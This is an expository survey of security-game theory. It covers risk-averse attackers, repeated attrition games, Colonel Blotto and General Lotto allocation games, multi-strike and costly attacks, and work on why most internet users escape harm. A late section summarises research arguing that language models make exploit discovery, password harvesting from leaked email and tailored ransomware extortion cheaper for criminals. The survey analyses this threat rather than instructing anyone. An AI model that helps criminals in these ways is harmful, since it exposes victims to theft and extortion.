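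*Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) shows how much a defender can lose to a risk-averse attacker when the defender's losses differ from the attacker's gains. In its example, one guard protects two targets. The attacker wins 1 at the first or 2 at the second, and loses 1 if it fails at either. Coverage of 40% and 60% gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 at both. The standard solution assumes that the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favor by picking the second target. A risk-averse attacker picks the first, where it is more likely to succeed, and the defender's loss there can be arbitrarily large. Always guarding the first target would have limited the loss to 1.

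The same paper proves that in a zero-sum game, the defender's best plan against a risk-neutral attacker is also its best guarantee against attackers whose aversion to risk is unknown. A risk-neutral attacker chooses the target with the highest expected loss for the defender, so no other attacker can do more damage. A defender who knew the attacker's exact attitude to risk could do better. Against the attacker that weighs prizes by their square roots, coverage of about 43%, 37% and 20% makes the target worth 5 only just the most attractive and cuts the defender's expected loss from 4.71 to about 4.0.

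In both of these cases the risk-averse attacker still picks a single target. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models an attacker that spreads its attacks across targets. The attacker values uncertain payoffs using a convex risk measure, a rule that favours mixing over a single gamble. In the experiments, this measure gives more weight to bad outcomes as a parameter θ rises. At θ = 0 the attacker cares only about the average payoff.

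Sinha tested the model on a game built from 1,592 GPS-collar readings from four elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, which an earlier project had grouped into ten sites. Two patrols protect the sites, and a poacher who sees the patrol probabilities chooses where to go. A patrol at a site reduces the stakes there by four-fifths for both sides, and sites near the river, an escape route, are worth up to twice as much to the poacher. The animals' location is uncertain, and each site's probability equals its share of the readings. Each patrol covers one site in the simple version, but in the general version it can visit several, at a travel cost, and the two patrols together can cover up to seven.

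The table gives the attacker's highest probability of striking any one site, averaged over different levels of defender risk aversion. An even split over ten sites would give 0.1.

| Attacker's risk aversion (θ) | Simple patrols | General patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.268 |

As the attacker spread out, the defender in the simple version moved coverage towards the sites where elephants were most often found. Sinha also computed patrol plans from the earlier 70% of the readings and tested them on the later 30%, letting the attacker adapt. Planning for the attacker's risk aversion left the defender essentially no worse off. It helped most with simple patrols against the most risk-averse attacker, and hardly at all with general patrols.

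The two models make different predictions about how the attacker spreads its attacks because they treat its randomising differently. In Qian and colleagues' model, the attacker weighs the risk of one attack at one place. In Sinha's model, the attacker first averages over its own choices and the defender's, and then weighs only the remaining risk, which comes from not knowing where the animals are. In one of Sinha's two-action examples, one action yields 3/4 in the first state of the world and 1/4 in the second, the other action yields the reverse, and an even mixture counts as a certain 1/2. Averaging first is reasonable for a gang that splits up or makes many trips, but less so for a single poacher on one trip, who still ends up in one place.

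The elephants' locations are real data, but the poacher's behaviour is calculated, and nobody observed poachers in the park spreading out in this way. The values of θ depend on how Sinha scaled the payoffs, so they do not correspond to any measured attitude to risk. The experiment therefore shows how far risk aversion of this kind could spread out attacks, not whether real attackers have it.

### When rounds repeat

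An attacker that can strike again has to consider how a successful attack changes its later options. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott 2025, revised 2026) extends the one-strike game to several rounds. A successful attack destroys the asset, and a stopped one leaves it standing. The defender chooses new coverage before each round, and the attacker sees it. Each round can still be solved like a one-strike game if the payoffs at every target include what each side expects from later rounds.

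Their worked example has three assets, one guard and two rounds. The attacker gains 1 by destroying A and nothing if the guard is there. At B and C it gains 4 if it succeeds and loses 7 if it fails. If one round remains and all three assets survive, the guard's best strategy is to protect A with probability 38% and B and C with probability 31% each, and the attacker expects to gain 0.62. If only B and C survive, the guard protects each with probability 50%, and the attacker expects to lose 1.5.

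Destroying A in the first round therefore gives the attacker 1 now but an expected loss of 1.5 in the second round, for a total of −0.5. If the guard stops the attack on A, the attacker gets nothing now but can expect 0.62 later, because A survives into the next round, so guarding A makes attacking it more attractive. The defender's best first-round plan is to leave A unguarded, put 45% coverage on each of B and C, and leave a tenth of the guard's time unused. The attacker then expects −0.5 over the two rounds whichever asset it strikes. By the usual convention, it breaks ties in the defender's favor, so it strikes C.

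The defender abandons A only if both sides value the second round at about 47% or more of the first. Otherwise, the guard still spends some of his time at A.

The result also depends on the attacker having to strike in every round, even at a loss. When Iqbal and colleagues let the attacker decline to strike, the best first-round coverage returned to about 35%, 32% and 32%, and all guard time was used. They then searched several thousand random two-round games of the same size, concentrating on the payoffs most likely to produce the reversal, and found none that did. They consider forced attacks natural in combat, where one side has already committed its forces, but a stronger assumption for poaching or illegal fishing, where an attacker loses little by staying home. It is still unknown whether the reversal can occur in any game where the attacker may wait.

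## Colonel Blotto games with battlefields of unequal value

So far the attacker has struck one target at a time, even when rounds repeat. In a Colonel Blotto game, both sides send forces to all the targets at once, and each side's payoff is the total value of the targets it wins. Examples include two election campaigns dividing advertising money among regions, and a company's security staff facing an attacker with enough computing power to work on many of its websites at once. In the one-strike game, the defender's best plan never guards a target worth less than the cutoff, but this rule usually fails when both sides can fight everywhere.

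### The two games

Two sides compete over n battlefields. Battlefield i is worth vᵢ to both sides, and the values add up to V. The weaker side has a budget of force X, and the stronger side has a budget Y ≥ X. Each side decides how much force to send to each battlefield without seeing the other's choice. Forces can be divided into any amounts, and unused force is worth nothing. Whichever side sends more force to a battlefield wins its whole value, and if both send the same amount, they split the value equally.

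In the Colonel Blotto game, every allocation a side might choose must fit within its budget, whereas in the General Lotto game only the average must. In Lotto, a side with a budget of 1 may send 1.5 on one occasion if it sends less on others. The Lotto rule suits a side that can borrow against next month's money, but it is a poor model of a garrison of fixed size.

The Lotto game is much easier to solve. In both games, a side's expected payoff depends only on how likely each amount of force is at each battlefield, not on how the amounts are combined across battlefields. A Lotto player can choose these probabilities separately for each battlefield, as long as the average forces add up to the budget. A Blotto player must also combine the amounts so that they meet the budget every time the game is played.

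### The General Lotto solution

When both sides share the same values, the equilibrium is short enough to state in two lines. On battlefield i:

- The stronger side draws its force at random between 0 and 2vᵢY/V, with every amount in that range equally likely.
- The weaker side sends nothing with probability 1 − X/Y, and otherwise draws from the same range.

*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) proves that no other distributions form an equilibrium when the values are shared, and traces a closely related result to Bell and Cover in 1980.

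On average, the stronger side sends half of the top of the range to battlefield i, or vᵢY/V, which adds up to its budget Y across all battlefields. The weaker side sends a force there only X/Y of the time, so its average is vᵢX/V, which adds up to its budget X.

Neither side can do better. If the weaker side sends a force of x to battlefield i, it wins there with probability xV/(2vᵢY). Multiplying by the value vᵢ gives an expected gain of xV/(2Y), which is the same on every battlefield. Each unit of force therefore gains V/(2Y), or less if the force exceeds the top of the stronger side's range, so a total force of X gains at most XV/(2Y).

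If the weaker side stays away from battlefield i, the stronger side wins it with any force at all. Sending y there has an expected value of vᵢ(1 − X/Y) + yXV/(2Y²). The first term does not depend on y, and the second again depends on y in the same way for every battlefield. Summed over all battlefields, the expected value is V(1 − X/(2Y)), which equals V minus the weaker side's expected payoff.

### The five targets again

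In this example, the battlefields are targets worth 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1, with total value V = 26. The weaker side has a budget of 1 and the stronger side a budget of 2.

| Target value | Top of the range | Stronger side's average force | Weaker side's average force | Weaker side's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
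| 2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | 6.50 |

The weaker side skips each target half the time. When it does send a force, it wins half the time, so it wins each target a quarter of the time and expects to win 6.5 of the total value of 26. The result doesn't depend on which side defends, so a defender expects to hold 19.5 with the larger budget and 6.5 with the smaller one.

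Paarporn and Marden point out that the payoff depends only on the total value and the ratio of the budgets, not on the number of battlefields or how the value is spread among them. If a sixth target worth 10 is added, the weaker side still wins a quarter of the total, now 9 of 36, and the stronger side's average force at the target worth 5 falls from 0.38 to 0.28. In the one-strike game with one guard, the same addition left the target worth 5 unguarded.

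### Why neither side writes off the cheap targets

Suppose the stronger side gives up the targets worth 2 and 1 and spreads its 2 units over the other three by the same rule. The weaker side can then take both abandoned targets with a token force, gaining 3, and use almost its whole budget on the top three, where it earns another 5.75. Its total rises from 6.5 to nearly 8.75. If instead the weaker side gives up the bottom two, its winnings fall to 5.75 once the stronger side adjusts.

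An attacker with a single strike who hits a low-value target gives up the chance to hit a high-value one, so the presence of high-value targets deters attacks on low-value ones. A Blotto opponent gives up almost nothing by sending a little force to a low-value battlefield. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in every equilibrium of the General Lotto game, both sides send some force, on average, to every battlefield, even when they disagree about the values. Permanently unguarded sites are therefore a feature of games with few strikes, not of allocation games in general.

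They can return if forces come only in large units. If each side has a single indivisible unit, both will always send it to the target worth 10 and leave all the others empty, and each expects 13. A side that switched to the target worth 8 would win that target, lose the one worth 10 and split the rest, for a total of 12.

The link between force and value also depends on payoffs adding up across targets. Paarporn and Marden describe a Lotto game in which the defender succeeds only if it holds every target, as when one breach compromises a whole network, so the targets' individual values don't matter. The defender sends the same randomly drawn amount to every target, and the attacker puts everything into one target picked at random. The defender does as well as it would in the ordinary game against an opponent with the attacker's budget multiplied by the number of targets. With five targets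 and twice the attacker's budget, it holds every target only 20% of the time.

### Forces the opponent can see

On average, each side allocates its forces in proportion to target value. This was a poor rule for a single guard facing a single strike, but it works here because the actual amounts vary unpredictably around the average. If the stronger side sent exactly 0.77, 0.62, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.08 every time, an opponent who knew this could send slightly more to the targets worth 10 and 2, using just over 0.92 of its single unit, and win 12.

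Some defences, however, cannot be moved or hidden. Paarporn and Marden report the solution of a Lotto game in which one side first places some of its force in public and both sides then allocate the rest in secret. The first side does best to place its public force in proportion to the targets' values. At the five targets, a defender with 2 units facing an attacker with 1 unit expects to hold 19.5 of the total value of 26 when all its force is movable, about 19.0 when half is fixed in advance, and 13 when all of it is.

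In this example, the defender loses very little by fixing half of its defence in place but a great deal by fixing the rest. Most of the benefit of unpredictability comes from the first few movable units, at least when the defender is stronger.

### When the two sides disagree about the values

Kovenock and Roberson mainly study a game in which each side assigns its own values to the battlefields. To solve it, they treat each battlefield as an auction in which both bidders pay their bids whether they win or not. Each side's budget has a shadow price, λ, the amount its payoff would rise with one more unit of force. A side with a tight budget has a high λ and acts as if every battlefield were worth less to it.

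On each battlefield, sides A and B compare v_A/λ_A with v_B/λ_B, where v is a side's value for the battlefield and λ is its shadow price. The side with the higher ratio always sends a force, while the other sometimes stays away, more often when the gap is bigger. So each side can act as the stronger one on some battlefields and the weaker one on others, even if their budgets are equal.

The shadow prices must make both sides spend exactly their budgets on average. Only one pair of prices does this when the two sides value each battlefield equally, but several pairs may do so when their valuations differ, and each pair gives a separate equilibrium.

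In Kovenock and Roberson's example, the two sides have equal budgets. Scaled to 20 battlefields and a total value of 100 for each side, the example has two battlefields worth 5 to each side, nine worth 9 to A and 1 to B, and nine worth 1 to A and 9 to B. Kovenock and Roberson find five equilibria. The last two columns of the table follow from their formulas.

| Equilibrium | A's payoff | B's payoff | Share of A's budget spent on B's nine favourites | Share of B's budget spent there |
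|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6 | 53.8 | 67% | 97% |
| 2 | 86.5 | 76.2 | 14% | 72% |
| 3 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 76.2 | 86.5 | 3% | 41% |
| 5 | 53.8 | 92.6 | under 1% | 16% |

In the first equilibrium, A puts two-thirds of its budget into battlefields it hardly values. B has to use nearly all of its budget to defend them and so leaves A's favourites almost uncontested, which is why A can commit so much elsewhere. Each plan is the best reply to the other, so B cannot do better by changing its plan alone. The fifth equilibrium is the same with the roles reversed.

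In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium plan of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium plan of the other, so it does not matter if the two sides have different equilibria in mind. Here, however, if A plays its plan from the first equilibrium and B plays its plan from the fifth, each wins only about 40, less than either gets in any of the five.

Kovenock and Roberson show that multiple equilibria remain after small changes to the budgets and to every value. Their theory does not predict which equilibrium two real opponents would reach, so a planner who computes one of the five equilibria and treats it as a forecast could be badly wrong, even with perfect information about both sides' values.

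### Budgets that must hold every time

In the Lotto solution for the five targets, the weaker side has a budget of 1 but sends as much as 1.54 to the target worth 10. About one time in six, it sends more than its whole budget to that target alone. A side that must stay within its budget every time can't do this, so 6.5 is not the answer to the exact-budget game.

The Lotto solution is also an equilibrium of the Blotto game, with the same payoffs, when each player's forces can be drawn jointly so that the force on each battlefield has its Lotto distribution and the total always equals the budget.

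Kovenock and Roberson credit Gross in 1950 and Laslier in 2002 with a method for equal budgets that works for any number of battlefields. A player sorts the battlefields into three groups and draws a triangle whose sides are as long as the groups' total values. The five targets can form groups of 10, 8 and 5 + 2 + 1, which gives sides of 10, 8 and 8. The player then picks a point inside the triangle and measures its distance to each side. Each target gets a force equal to its value times the distance to its group's side, scaled to the budget. The total force is the same wherever the point is, because the three distances, each multiplied by the length of its side, add up to twice the triangle's area.

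The point has to be chosen so that each distance is spread evenly over its range. One way is to rest a ball on the triangle, just wide enough for its shadow to touch all three sides, pick a random spot on its surface and take the point directly below. The method works in this form when no battlefield holds more than half of the total value. (If the values allow four groups of equal worth, the construction needs a small change.)

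Unequal budgets are harder. Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry (2014), in *The heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, solved the case in which there are enough battlefields of every value. If nᵢ is the number of battlefields that share a particular value, their condition is

2/nᵢ < X/Y

for every value on the list, which requires at least three of each. Each side gives every group of equal battlefields a fixed part of its budget, in proportion to the group's total value. It randomises only within the groups, using Roberson's method for equal battlefields. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium payoffs are then unique and equal to the Lotto payoffs.

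The five targets fail this condition because no two have the same value. If the weaker side were half as strong as its opponent, the condition would require five targets of each value. Real targets seldom occur in groups of equal value.

A later condition is much weaker. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) reports that earlier work established that the Lotto forces can be made to fit if and only if the most valuable battlefield holds no more than X/(2Y) of the total value. Above that limit, the largest force assigned to that battlefield would exceed the weaker side's budget. With budgets of 1 and 2, the limit is a quarter. The target worth 10 holds 38% of the total value of 26, so the five targets fail again. Two of each would be enough, because each of the most valuable targets would then hold 19%.

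Even without an exact solution, we know that the weaker side's expected payoff from the five targets is between 4.71 and 6.5. No target is worth more than half of the total, so the stronger side can still draw its Lotto forces within its budget and hold the weaker side to 6.5. The weaker side can guarantee itself 4.71 by ignoring the Lotto plan and putting its single unit on one target, chosen with the one-strike attacker's probabilities. An opponent with 2 units can then outbid it at one target or tie with it at two, which is the same position as one guard against one strike.

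The gap can be wide when one side is much stronger. Once Y is more than nX, the stronger side can send more than X to every battlefield and win them all. With budgets of 1 and 6 at the five targets, the weaker side gets nothing, but the Lotto formula still gives it 2.17. Paarporn and Marden write that the two games' payoffs converge as the number of battlefields grows, and that the Lotto figure is already accurate with about ten. Their comparison uses battlefields of equal value, so ten may not be enough when one target is dominant.

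### Two battlefields

In 2015, Macdonell and Mastronardi completed Gross and Wagner's solution for two battlefields by describing all the equilibria. With only two battlefields, a side must take forces from one to add them to the other, so it chooses among a few fixed plans instead of using the even spread of forces in the Lotto solution.

Suppose the battlefields are the two warehouses worth 6 and 4, and the budgets are 1 and 1.7. The weaker side can put everything on one warehouse or the other. The stronger side can send 1.1 to the larger and 0.6 to the smaller, or the reverse. The warehouse that receives 1.1 is safe, and the weaker side wins the other if it has put everything there. This is the same problem as the thief and the watchman, so the weaker side's expected winnings are 2.4. Splitting its budget would not help. The Lotto formula gives 2.94.

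The payoff stays at 2.4 for any stronger budget between 1.5 and 2. When that budget is 1.4, the weaker side has a third useful plan, an even split, and its expected winnings jump to 3.16. They stay there until the stronger budget falls to about 1.33, and then jump again. A small increase in the defence budget can make a large difference close to one of these thresholds, but makes none in the middle of a step.

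### What algorithms can compute

Soldiers, patrol boats and inspectors come in whole units, so the number of ways to divide them among battlefields is finite but large. A side with 100 units and five battlefields has about 4.6 million. Computer scientists avoid listing them all by treating the budget as a flow that passes through the battlefields in turn, with some of the remaining units staying at each one and the rest moving on. A mixed strategy then only has to specify the probability of each step, which takes at most about 26,000 numbers in this example. The equilibrium is the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Kaźmierowski (2025), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, credits the first polynomial-time method to Ahmadinejad and colleagues in 2019, and this more practical version to Behnezhad and colleagues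 in 2023.

Kaźmierowski extends the method to forces that cost something to raise or send. The extension adds an imaginary battlefield that receives each side's unused units, with payoffs that represent the money saved. The enlarged game is zero-sum, has the same equilibria and can be solved with the same linear program.

When units are costly, both sides can do worse in one equilibrium than in another. In one of Kaźmierowski's examples there are two battlefields, each worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and each unit costs 1. A first unit at a battlefield improves the result by exactly what it costs, so sending nothing and sending one unit to each battlefield are both equilibrium plans. Both sides end with 0 if they send nothing, but if they both send one unit to each battlefield, they tie everywhere and end with −2.

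In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025), allocating forces is the first stage, and the two sides then play a further game on each battlefield with the forces they have there. If forces come in whole units and payoffs are summed across battlefields, an equilibrium always exists and a linear program finds it. If the result depends only on the worst battlefield and both sides allocate forces, there may be no equilibrium. When only the defender allocates forces, an equilibrium exists again. The other side then behaves like an attacker who first picks one battlefield and then decides how to fight there, which brings the model close to the one-strike game.

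For finely divisible forces, Bichler and Ghosh give two algorithms. The first is exact and very fast, and applies when no battlefield holds more than X/(2Y) of the total value. It merges the battlefields into at most four groups, draws forces for the groups that add up to the budget, and then divides each group's force among its battlefields. The second is approximate, but works for any budgets and any battlefield values that both sides share. It finds plans from which neither side could gain more than a chosen fraction of the total value, the tolerance, by switching. For the five targets, a tolerance of 1% would limit that gain to 0.26. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the running time by at least 32.

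Rounding the forces to a grid and using the methods for whole units can fail however fine the grid, as Bichler and Ghosh show. In a game with two battlefields, they exhibit an exact equilibrium on the grid from which one side could gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an amount between the grid points. The gain is possible because slightly exceeding an amount the opponent often chooses turns ties into wins. This problem affects resources such as money or computing time, but not troops, who come in whole units.

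These results all rely on the game being zero-sum or equivalent to a zero-sum one. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, study two-player games in which forces come in whole units, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss, and a player's payoff on a battlefield can rise in steps with the force sent there. They prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only two battlefields. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large family of equilibrium problems for which no fast method is known. They also show that the problem is tractable when the mismatch between the players' payoffs has a simple enough structure.

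Adding players also makes equilibria harder to find. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) shows that the problem is hard for games with many players who each have their own values and split ties equally. Pollatos and Kontogiannis show that five players are enough. The difficulty depends on the rule for ties, which most modellers treat as a detail. If every player tied for the highest force instead receives the full value, an equilibrium without randomising exists and is easy to find.

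No general formula exists for two sides with unequal budgets and three or more battlefields when the top battlefield holds too large a share of the value. Paarporn and Marden still called such formulas elusive in 2026. The approximate algorithm can now compute approximate solutions for any particular case where both sides assign the same values to the battlefields. The problem remains largely open when the sides' values differ and each must keep exactly to its budget. Kovenock and Roberson's Lotto equilibria carry over to that case only when there are enough battlefields with each pair of values. In their example, with the mix of value pairs held fixed, the symmetric equilibrium meets this condition with 40 battlefields, while the two most lopsided equilibria need 260.

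## What changes when attacks are many or cheap

Many real attackers can hit a few targets at once, which places them between an attacker with a single strike and a Blotto player who fights on every battlefield. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, argue that the usual assumption of a single target rarely holds in practice, since a network intruder can disable several servers together and a poacher can maintain many snares. The results for single-strike attackers still hold when the attacker can hit slightly more targets, but not when it can hit many more.

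### Two strikes, then three

This example has the same five targets, worth 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1, and the same single guard, but the attacker now strikes several different targets at once and collects the value of each unguarded one. With two strikes, the guard's best plan does not change, and the attacker expects to collect 9.41, twice its expected gain from one strike.

According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, an attacker with L strikes can multiply each of its one-strike probabilities by L, as long as no result exceeds 1. A guard then prevents L times as much loss at every target, so the defender has no reason to move the guard. The one-strike probabilities are 0.24, 0.29 and 0.47, and doubling them gives 0.47, 0.59 and 0.94. Tripling them would give 1.41 for the target worth 5, which is impossible.

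With three strikes, the attacker always hits the target worth 5. The guard stops going there because his time prevents more loss at the targets worth 10 and 8. His best plan is to spend 80% of his time at the target worth 10 and 20% at the target worth 8. At 80% coverage, the top target yields an expected 2, the same as the unguarded target worth 2, so with any more coverage the attacker would move that strike to the target worth 2. The attacker expects 2 + 6.4 + 5 = 13.4, compared with 14.1 if the guard had kept his old plan.

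| Strikes | Coverage of 10 | of 8 | of 5 | Attacker's expected gain | Gain with no guard | Loss the guard prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 18 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 13.4 | 23 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 15.2 | 25 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 26 | 10.0 |

In the one-strike game, an unguarded target is safe because the attacker gains more by striking elsewhere. Here the target worth 5 is unguarded and the attacker hits it every time. The defender gives it up because the guard can save more elsewhere. A stronger attacker can therefore make the best defence cover fewer targets, and an attack on an unguarded target does not prove that the plan was wrong. With five strikes, the attacker hits every target wherever the guard is, so the guard should stay at the most valuable one.

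The defender may not know how many strikes are coming. In this example, guessing too low does less harm than guessing too high. The one-strike plan loses an extra 0.7 against three strikes, while the three-strike plan loses an extra 2.0 against two. Chen and colleagues show how to compute the best plan when the defender can put a probability on each number of strikes. They also study a defender who has no such probabilities and learns over many rounds, while the number of strikes changes in any way. They prove that this defender's total shortfall, relative to the best fixed plan in hindsight, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so after a hundred times as many rounds the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes the defender knows what each target is worth to each type of attacker.

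When the two sides' stakes differ, a defense plan that works whether or not the attacker can observe the guards first is usually available against one strike, but may not be against several. Suppose the defender badly wants to prevent an attack on one target, but a guard there would do little to limit the damage. If the attacker watches first, posting a guard there is worthwhile because it sends the attacker elsewhere. If the attacker cannot see the guard, the guard deters nobody and is more useful at another target that the attacker will also hit. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, give a fast method for finding an equilibrium when both sides move at once, and prove that the best plan against an attacker who watches first is NP-hard to compute.

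All of these calculations add up the values of the targets hit. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that this misses the dependencies between targets in complex networks. If two bridges serve an island, losing one means a detour and losing both cuts the island off, so the combined loss is greater than the sum of the two separate losses. Adding the values can also overstate the loss. Once a power station is out of action, destroying the only line that leads from it does little further damage. With a single strike the problem hardly arises, because the defender needs only the value of losing each target alone.

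### A price on every attack

Most attackers can strike as often as they like, but each attempt takes money or time, or carries risk. Suppose the attacker sees the coverage, can strike any number of the five targets at the same cost per attempt, and strikes a target only if the expected gain exceeds that cost. A target worth less than the cost is then safe without a guard.

| Cost of each attack | Coverage of 10 | of 8 | of 5 | Targets attacked | Expected loss | Loss with no guard |
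|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | none | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 | 6.4 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 8, 5 | 10.6 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 8, 5 | 11.4 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 8, 5, 2 | 14.2 | 25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 8, 5, 2, 1 | 16.0 | 26 |

As attacks become cheaper, lower-value targets become worth attacking. The target worth 2 is safe when an attack costs 2 or more but is lost every time when an attack costs 1, even though its value and protection haven't changed.

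The one-strike cutoff of 4.71 is also the lowest attack cost at which one guard can deter every attack, because his best one-strike plan holds the attacker's expected gain at every target to 4.71 or less. Just below that cost, he must leave at least one target worth attacking, and the expected loss jumps from zero to about 4.7. If the attacker's costs are falling, a defender who has seen no attacks for years may therefore be close to the cutoff without knowing it.

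The guard prevents the most loss when attacks have an intermediate cost. He saves 10 when attacks are free, 18 when they cost 5, and 10 again when they cost 8. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, finds the same pattern in a more general model where the attacker has an opportunity cost, meaning whatever it loses by attacking, including through retaliation or lost foreign aid. Raising a low opportunity cost makes protection more valuable, because protection can then deter the attacker. When the opportunity cost is high, attacks are already rare and protection has little left to prevent. Bier uses this to explain why countries spend little on defence against their allies. She reads the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that al-Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than people had believed, which would justify the higher spending that followed.

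### Why most internet users escape harm

Close to two billion people were online around 2010, many of them careless about security, yet most came to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the cost of attacks. An attacker who targets people in bulk has to pay for every attempt, including the failures, so the average return matters. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. This differs from the case security specialists often consider, in which a determined attacker targets a single victim and will find the weakest link in that person's defences.

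Valuable targets can be safe when attackers can't tell them from worthless ones. Suppose a criminal can attack a million accounts at a cost of 3 each, and one account in a hundred holds 200 while the rest hold nothing. Attacking them all would cost 3 million and bring in 2 million, so the criminal wouldn't do it, even though 10,000 of the accounts hold far more than an attack costs. If the criminal could identify those accounts, attacking only them would make a profit of nearly 2 million. If the cost per account fell to 1 instead, attacking every account would make a profit of 1 million, and the 990,000 people with nothing to steal would be attacked too.

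This kind of safety can end in two ways, either because attacks become cheaper or because valuable victims become easier to pick out. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper on the same puzzle, separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need effort for each one. An attacker who has to put effort into each victim reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by finding victims of above-average value. According to the paper, this works only if value is both visible and very concentrated, with a few people holding a great deal and most holding little.

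Florêncio and Herley's explanation applies to attackers who want a profit. People with a personal enemy, or organisations that a government wants to spy on, can take much less reassurance from it, because those attackers do not care about the average return over a million people.

### What language models do to the cost

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models will end part of this protection. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building an exploit for it. That fixed cost is why criminals concentrate on software with millions of users. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

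Suppose each victim yields 1 and the fixed cost is 500,000 for the popular program and 50,000 for the obscure one. Attacking the popular program makes a profit of 9.5 million, while attacking the obscure one loses 40,000. If automation cuts both costs to a tenth, the popular program's profit rises only slightly, to 9.95 million, but the obscure one now makes a profit of 5,000. Lower costs therefore matter most for low-value targets, because they can make unprofitable attacks profitable.

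Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about what happens after a break-in. Criminals have had to choose between putting great effort into one rich victim, such as a bank, and doing the same crude thing to millions. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, is the typical mass attack because nearly everybody wants their files back. It treats all victims alike, and it fails against people who keep backups. A model that can read what is on a machine could instead work out what that particular victim would pay most to protect, which in the older papers' terms makes value visible.

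A language model's mistakes matter less to criminals than to most other users. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that did not exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

The paper's cost evidence only partly supports its argument. In one experiment, a conventional scanning tool searched a public archive of half a million emails from the energy company Enron. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. But the conventional scan cost about $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost between $60 and $100. The language model was more profitable only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents to the thief. Carlini and colleagues accept that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Their argument depends on prices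 falling, and they note that a small model of the time outperformed the original GPT-4 on this task at a hundredth of the price.

Carlini and colleagues also limited their claim to criminals after money. Models in early 2025 were worse than human experts at finding and using weaknesses, so they expected the models to add little to what well-funded states could already do. More capable models would extend the argument to targets that are worth more and better protected. The formula also leaves out the defender. If a model lets a criminal search an obscure program for flaws at little cost, the program's maintainers can do the same, if it still has any.

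These experiments measured what models could do and at what price, not whom criminals choose to attack. If the argument is right, though, the typical ransomware victim should get smaller as attacks get cheaper, and demands should depend more on what each victim holds. Smaller victims alone would be weak evidence, because large companies may have improved their defences and pushed criminals towards easier targets. The total number of attacks helps to separate the two explanations, because lower costs give criminals a reason to attack more often and switching targets does not.

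### Too many targets to protect

Deflection, the shift of attacks to other targets when one is better protected, is the basis of a much more sceptical view of protection. About a third of US homeland security spending went on making possible terrorist targets less vulnerable, and Mueller (2010), in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, argues that most of this was futile. The country has something like five million commercial buildings and very few terrorists, and an attacker who finds one place protected can go to another that is about equally important. He gives the example of a programme to protect some 200 important bridges in a country with about 590,000 highway overpasses.

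By the cutoff formula, if N targets have the same value and m guards protect them, a single strike is worth (N − m)/N of that value. One guard among five equal targets lowers the attacker's gain by 20%, and one guard among a thousand lowers it by 0.1%.

Two of Mueller's premises are somewhat inconsistent. He says that terrorists choose targets almost at random, often because they live nearby, but also that they readily move on from a protected target. An attacker who chooses at random and ignores defences is not deflected by them, so a guard is useful whenever such an attacker happens to come to him. An attacker who moves on after seeing a guard is choosing between targets, and may care a good deal about which is worth more. When there are a great many similar targets, though, both premises lead to much the same conclusion, because a guard seldom meets a random attacker and a careful one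 avoids him.

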